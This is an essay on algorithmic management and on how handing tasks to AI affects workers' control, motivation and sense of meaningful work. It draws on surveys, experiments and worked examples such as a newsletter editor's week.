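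Respondents' moods can also distort survey results. According to the gig-work study, workers who are already stressed may pay more attention to penalties, and successful workers may both like the app's guidance and feel less strain. The study's questionnaire measured everything at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

Surveys can also understate the harm from monitoring. If the workers who suffer most resign, a survey of current staff will miss them.

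According to *The algorithmic management paradox*, a 2026 review, the evidence is strongest that controlling surveillance causes psychological harm and that autonomy is important. The evidence on long-term performance is weaker. Employers therefore have good reason to be careful with monitoring, but they can't use the survey results to predict how many of their own staff will become exhausted.

### How workers take back control

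Workers who officially lose control over their jobs often find other ways to regain some, most simply by refusing tasks. If 30 of a month's 40 refusals concern the same loading bay, the manager should inspect it, because workers, like the managers at Peru's environmental agency, know things that the database does not contain. The floor may be slippery, or the software may allow too little time.

Other workers manipulate the software. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport all switched off their apps shortly before planes landed. The software registered a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers then logged back in. A manager could treat this as cheating and block it, but it was also a sign that many drivers thought the normal fares were too low.

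When workers game their scores in ways that make the work worse, it is especially strong evidence that the software is using a bad measure. If call-centre agents start filling their conversations with cheerful phrases because these raise their scores, the software is no longer measuring good service, and punishing the agents would not fix that.

Workers also share information to learn how the software treats them. For example, ten couriers who compare records of which orders they declined and what the app offered next can start to work out whether it penalises refusals. If staff spend their own time doing this, the employer has probably explained the rules badly.

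Such tactics can backfire. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (2026) uses interviews with 37 managers at digital labour platforms to examine whether workers inadvertently strengthen the systems they resist. This could happen if each trick exposes a weakness that the company then fixes. The drivers would lose their trick and still have the low fares, unless they could bargain over those directly.

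Official control over the software is safer for workers than a workaround, but its measured benefit is modest. In *The moderating role of techno-related control*, a study of sport science professionals, algorithmic management had a weaker link with stress among those with more control over the technology they used. This difference explained only about 2% of the variation in stress, so employers still have to keep the workload reasonable.

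### Before and after the software arrives

An employer can protect job control with a few measures, most of which are cheaper before it signs a contract.

1. Write down which decisions workers will keep, such as the order of their tasks and when to take a short break, and check that the software allows this.
2. Involve workers before choosing a system. Pannini and Benassi found that consultation often came after the decision to adopt AI. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that workers can help define the problem, choose the data and agree on what counts as fair, and that their representatives should help to assess the risks.
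3. Start with task assignment alone. Add monitoring of individuals only for a specific purpose, such as safety, and don't use those records to set pay.
4. Ask staff anonymously, before the launch and again after three and twelve months, whether they can choose the order of their tasks, change their pace and take a break when they need one. The 11-item questionnaire in *Algorithmic Management*, which Röttgen and colleagues developed with 1,005 workers, measures how far people feel that software has taken over the steps of their work.
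5. Introduce the software at some randomly chosen sites first. If exhaustion rises from 20% to 28% there and from 20% to 25% elsewhere, the software probably accounts for about three points of the rise. With only a few sites, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.
6. Extend the right of appeal to scores and targets, and train the managers who hear these appeals to understand how the software sets them.
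7. Agree beforehand on results that would lead the employer to switch off a feature. If the share of staff who can take a break when they need one falls from 80% to 60%, for example, the countdown on the scanner should go, even if output has risen.

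## How handing work to AI changes what people find meaningful in it

*Meaningful work* is work that the person doing it finds worthwhile, for example because it uses skill or helps others. A warehouse worker whose scanner sets her pace loses control to software that somebody else chose. A writer or programmer who hands her own work to an AI keeps more control, because she gives the instructions and can reject the result. But if the AI takes the parts she liked, her job may become less meaningful even if it gets easier.

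### From making to checking

In 1976 the psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham proposed the *job characteristics model*, which explains people's motivation through five features of their work. Suppose a programmer used to write the software for an online shop and now reviews code that an AI writes.

| Characteristic | When she writes the code | When she reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | She designs, writes, tests and repairs | She mostly reads and judges |
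| Whole tasks | She follows a feature from idea to release | She sees pieces of many features |
| Significance | Customers depend on her work | They still do, and a missed error could harm them |
| Autonomy | She decides how to build it | She decides only whether to accept it |
| Feedback | The code works or fails as she goes along | She may never hear about the errors she missed |

In the model, the first three characteristics make work feel meaningful, autonomy makes people feel responsible for the results, and feedback lets them know the results. People whose jobs have more of all five should be more motivated and satisfied, perform better, and be less likely to miss work or quit.

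Hackman and Oldham also combined the five into a score, with each characteristic rated from 1 to 7:

motivating potential = (variety + whole tasks + significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback.

Suppose the programmer rates her old job 6, 6, 5, 6 and 6, in the order of the table, and her new one 4, 3, 5, 3 and 4. The score falls from 204 to 48. If she also writes the plan that the AI has to follow, and this returns her autonomy to 6, the score doubles to 96. Multiplying makes the differences look large, and later researchers found that adding the five ratings predicts satisfaction about as well. When the ratings are added, her total falls from 29 to 19 and rises back to 22. With either method, restoring her autonomy recovers only about 30% of the loss.

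The employer would have to restore something else too, perhaps by letting her review one feature from start to finish instead of pieces of ten. Telling her how many planted errors she caught would also give her some of the feedback that reviewers usually lack.

Some people would rather judge a design than type it out, so not everyone will dislike checking. *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023) argues that the link between work and meaning is much less clear than people commonly suppose and varies greatly between workers. The model is therefore useful for deciding what to ask staff about, but not for predicting how a particular programmer will feel.

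### Approving drafts, and going back to unaided work

An experiment with 285 students comes closest to testing what happens when a writer becomes a reviewer. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had each student write a 1,000-word story without AI and, on another day, one with ChatGPT. For the ChatGPT story, they randomly assigned each student to one of three arrangements. In the first, the AI came up with the idea and outlined, drafted and edited the story, while the student could only prompt it and accept or reject the result. In the second, the student came up with the idea and outline, and the AI did the rest. In the third, the student and the AI worked together throughout.

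Students who could only approve the AI's work were less satisfied than the other two groups. In essays they wrote afterwards, they expressed less pride in their stories, and one felt "super removed from the content". They rated the flexibility of the process 5.10 out of 7 without AI and 4.31 with it. Their change in overall quality between the two days was 0.43 points worse, on a seven-point scale, than that of the group that worked with the AI throughout.

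All three arrangements took about the same time. Employers may therefore lose little or no speed by letting writers come up with the idea and outline themselves, at least in work like this.

The evidence on satisfaction is weaker than these results suggest. When Hosanagar and Ahn compared how much each group's flexibility rating had changed since the first day, chance could explain the differences. They also used ChatGPT 3.5, a very old model. A current one would probably write better stories, but they expect the differences in satisfaction to last, because people want to exercise judgement and feel that the work is theirs. They accept that having people only approve the AI's work may suit routine tasks that give nobody much satisfaction. Letters confirming a repair request are probably one such task.

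Another set of experiments, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, examined what happens when people stop using the AI. In four studies, more than 3,500 people did ordinary office tasks, such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second without it, while others did both unaided (Fortune, 2025). The researchers summarise the results for managers in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*.

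The AI improved the work. Performance reviews, for instance, were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone. But when people moved on to a different task without AI, their intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) fell by an average of 11%, and their boredom rose by 20%. Those who had worked without AI throughout stayed fairly steady.

The drop came on the unaided task that followed the AI-assisted one, so it doesn't show that working with AI is itself boring. The researchers suggest that the AI removes the demanding parts that make a task stimulating, and that people feel less in control of the result. But people's sense of control recovered on the second task, just when they reported being bored, which counts against the explanation based on control. Perhaps writing an email by hand feels slow after watching ChatGPT do it. Either way, employees who alternate between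 the two kinds of work could do the demanding unaided tasks first, as the researchers recommend, and leave the AI-assisted ones for later in the day.

These experiments involved short tasks, so they can't show the effects of months of AI use. Wang and Li (2026), in *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout*, followed 313 employees in China for a month, which is longer but still too short to show those effects. Employees who used AI more at the start had slightly lower intrinsic motivation and slightly more burnout a month later, after adjustment for their earlier levels. Each standard deviation of AI use predicted a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations in both outcomes.

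That effect is small, since AI use accounted for only about 1% of the variation in later burnout. The link between AI use and motivation was not significant until Wang and Li adjusted for other factors. An unmeasured factor, such as a new project with tight deadlines, could also have led people both to use more AI and to lose interest in their work. Of the parts of burnout, AI use had its strongest link, at 0.30, with feeling less effective at work, and no significant link with emotional exhaustion. This would make sense if people who delegate a lot feel that the results are no longer their own achievement.

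Other research finds benefits. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links working with AI to greater engagement, partly because people found their work more meaningful and had more confidence in their creativity. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites studies in which employees found work more meaningful when they dealt with the AI directly, took part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome. The findings may differ because the studies measured different things. Wang and Li asked how much people used AI, for example whether they used it for most of their job, but not whether they led the work or only approved it.

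Aidan Toner-Rodgers reported in an often-quoted 2024 paper that materials scientists became less satisfied after their laboratory introduced an AI. MIT disavowed the paper in 2025, so the result should be left out altogether.

### Which tasks workers would hand over

If it matters which parts of a job people keep, employers need to know which parts workers would gladly give up. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about computer tasks from their own jobs, and asked 52 AI experts how well AI could do the same tasks. The resulting database, WORKBank, covers 844 tasks.

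After considering how much they enjoyed a task and whether they feared for their jobs, workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI to do the whole task. The average was above 3 for 46% of tasks but reached 4 for only 7%, so most of the enthusiasm was mild. In arts, design and media, only 17% of tasks averaged above 3. One worker in that field wanted help with tedious parts of the workflow but asked for "No content creation".

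The most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69% of favourable answers, was to free up time for high-value work. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed, with a correlation of −0.28 on a scale where 0 means no link and −1 means the most enjoyable tasks are always the least wanted for automation. The link between what workers wanted automated and what the experts thought AI could do was even weaker, at 0.17. An employer that automates whatever AI is good at will therefore often take away tasks that people would rather keep.

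Shao and colleagues also asked how much people should stay involved, using a five-level *Human Agency Scale*. At the first level the AI does the task alone, at the third the person and the AI are equal partners, and at the fifth the AI can't work without continuous human involvement. Workers most often chose the third level in 47 of the 104 occupations, and they generally wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary. Editing was the only occupation in which workers mostly chose the fifth level. The experts put most of computer programmers' tasks at the first.

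The question asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", though Shao and colleagues describe the answers as the level workers desired. An editor may have chosen the fifth level because she thought AI edits badly, not because she would miss editing. The answers therefore mix wishes with forecasts, and the forecasts date from early 2025, as do the experts' ratings. The question about handing over the whole task is better evidence of what people want.

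### A week with ten tasks

Suppose the housing association employs a newsletter editor. She has ten tasks a week, each taking four hours. She likes six of them: choosing topics, interviewing tenants, writing the main article, designing the cover, answering readers' letters and running a residents' panel. She dislikes transcribing interviews, writing minutes, updating the address list and checking invoices.

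The association wants an AI to take over four tasks, and she will spend an hour checking each one. It could hand over the four she dislikes or the four the AI does best, which are the transcripts, the minutes, the main article and the cover.

| Hours a week | Before | AI takes the four she dislikes | AI takes the four it does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks she likes | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| Tasks she dislikes | 16 | 0 | 8 |
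| Checking | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Free for other work | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Both choices free 12 hours, but with the second she loses the article and the cover and still has to do the address list and the invoices.

She wasn't especially unlucky, because only one of the 210 ways to pick four tasks out of ten consists of exactly the four she dislikes. If the AI's abilities were unrelated to her tastes, the four tasks it does best would include 2.4 that she likes on average, and at least two about 88% of the time. The correlation of 0.17 in WORKBank suggests that the real average would be only slightly lower, although it compares tasks across many jobs instead of within one person's week.

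The table makes the first choice look better than it is by assuming that each task the AI does takes an hour to check. If the AI is bad at address lists and invoices, and each takes three hours to check, the first choice frees only eight hours. The association would then lose four hours a week by keeping the article and the cover for the editor. It could also hand over just the transcripts and the minutes, which would free six hours and let her keep all the work she likes.

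How the free time is used matters even more than which tasks the AI takes. If she spends the 12 hours on more interviews and articles, she has 36 hours of work she likes under the first choice and 28 under the second. If her manager gives her 12 more AI drafts to check instead, those figures fall to 24 and 16. The choice of tasks therefore makes a difference of eight hours of work she likes each week, and the use of the free time makes a difference of 12. Under the first choice with extra drafts, she has exchanged 16 hours of tasks she dislikes for 16 hours of checking, and she has gained nothing if she dislikes checking just as much.

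### Where the free time goes

Employees may fill the time themselves, so managers don't always have to. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye studied an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed work there two days a week, followed internal messages and held more than 40 long interviews. The company paid for AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them.

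*AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (American Association for Physician Leadership, 2026) describes three changes. People took on tasks that others used to do. Designers and product managers, for example, began to write code. People also worked during breaks, for example by sending the AI a prompt over lunch or just before leaving their desks. And they did more things at once, often with several AI agents running in the background. One engineer had expected to save time but said, "You just work the same amount or even more."

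The engineers also had to coach colleagues who were coding with AI, correct their code and finish their incomplete work. A designer who starts to write code gains skill variety, which can make her job richer, but the engineer's job can become poorer because more of it is checking the designer's code.

In an interview with Counts for the University of California, Berkeley, Ye said that people described momentum and new abilities while prompting, but sometimes felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. An employer that asks staff for their opinion right after a session with the AI may therefore get overly positive answers.

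Ranganathan and Ye studied one company and had no similar company without AI to compare it with. A growing technology firm might have become busier anyway. Their observations are better evidence of how the extra work arises than of how much there is. They recommend that companies agree on norms for AI use, including protected pauses and fixed times for dealing with the AI's output, so that people don't react to every result as it appears.

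In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. Employees had reasons to be positive, because the company sells the AI they were asked about and their answers were not anonymous. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to reply.

On average, respondents used Claude in 59% of their work and said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of this assisted work themselves. This supports the idea that people hand over drudgery, but they would have enjoyed, or at least not minded, the other 56%. They also estimated that 27% of the assisted work would not have happened without Claude. Some of this was useful repair work that nobody had found time for. It may be satisfying to finish, but it is also additional work of the kind Ranganathan and Ye describe.

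The engineers disagreed about what they had lost. One who had programmed for 25 years called the change "the end of an era for me" and said feeling competent was a core part of job satisfaction. Another used to think the pleasure was in writing code, but concluded, "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code". The job characteristics model fits this disagreement well. Handing the coding to AI takes away the chance to practise a craft that some engineers love, but the work keeps its significance for those who care most about what the program does for its users.

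Some engineers also began taking questions to Claude before asking colleagues. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often, even though they got better answers and learned faster. About half the engineers reported no change in how they worked with their teams.

Respondents had also kept most design and planning for themselves, but many expected to delegate more of it as the models improved. More than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. Claude now writes most of the company's code, so respondents have probably lost more of the craft of coding than they reported in the survey.

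### Whether less drudgery means better work

*The Wonderful Machines*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes a hopeful view from the British politician Jo Swinson, who said that AI was taking over menial tasks and "giving us more time in the day for meaningful work". On this view, once machines do the routine work, people can spend that time on judgement, and their jobs consist mainly of decisions that need skill and experience.

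The argument assumes that the AI takes the drudgery and that people spend the freed time on better work. The newsletter editor's week shows how either assumption can fail. William Morris, the Victorian designer and socialist whom the magazine also quotes, thought machines could have ended "repulsive labour", but only if just and far-sighted people had controlled them.

Bankins and Formosa (2023), in *The Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) For Meaningful Work*, likewise think that the outcome depends largely on employers' choices. An AI can replace some of a person's tasks, create new work "tending the machine", or amplify the person's skills. They assess these three paths against a list of what makes work meaningful, based partly on Hackman and Oldham's. The list keeps whole tasks, skill, significance and autonomy, leaves out feedback, and adds *belongingness*, the feeling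 of being connected to other people through work. The senior engineer who missed the junior staff had lost some belongingness, which Hackman and Oldham's model does not include.

Bankins and Formosa consider work meaningful if it matters to the person doing it and is actually worthwhile. In their example of meaningless work, the Greek gods condemn Sisyphus to roll the same rock up a hill forever. The work is boring, helps nobody and isn't his choice. By this standard, a reviewer who approves every letter unread has meaningless work even if she is content, because her checking achieves nothing. If she reads the letters properly and stops one that overlooks a gas leak, her work is worthwhile, even if she finds it dull.

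Bankins and Formosa give several reasons why employers should care about meaningful work. It lets people use their reason and pursue their own goals, it is part of living well, and it tends to make people better off in other ways. But they also say that efficiency can sometimes outweigh these reasons, and that some workers would happily accept duller work for more money or leisure.

The surveys support the hopeful view as an account of what workers want. Most people who welcomed automation in WORKBank hoped to spend the saved time on something better, and Anthropic's engineers tended to give Claude the boring tasks when they could choose. In Hemmer's photograph experiment, people were more satisfied when the AI left them the pictures that suited them. The hopeful view has less support as a forecast of what employers will do. At Ranganathan and Ye's company, much of the saved time turned into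 more work, including checking. Hosanagar and Ahn's students liked the process least when the AI did the creative part and left them to approve the result. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, an October 2026 review, suggests that people who can choose how they use AI can rearrange their jobs around more inventive work, whereas rigid workflows encourage them just to comply.

Some drudgery is also worth keeping because people learn from it. An editor who transcribes her own interviews notices what tenants keep complaining about, which helps her choose next month's topics. Anthropic's engineers made the same point about debugging, which used to teach them how a whole system worked. People who hand over such tasks may get worse at the judgement they were supposed to have more time for, and they will also be less able to spot the AI's errors. An employer could have each new editor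 transcribe interviews for the first few months before handing the task to the AI.

People can also remain responsible for work after losing most of their part in it. *The dark side of Gen-AI-assisted clinical work collaboration* describes this risk for doctors and nurses when an AI drafts clinical texts or summarises records. A doctor who signs the AI's summary is responsible for any mistake in it but may feel little pride if it is good. Letting her decide what the summary should cover before the AI writes it would give her a larger part in the work.

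Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, disputes the common reply that people who lose meaning at work can simply replace it with other, often better, activities. They would at least need time for those activities, and an editor who still works 40 hours a week has no more free time than before, however much the AI does. The association could give her some of the 12 hours as time off on full pay, and the newsletter would still come out, since she and the AI would be doing the same ten tasks.
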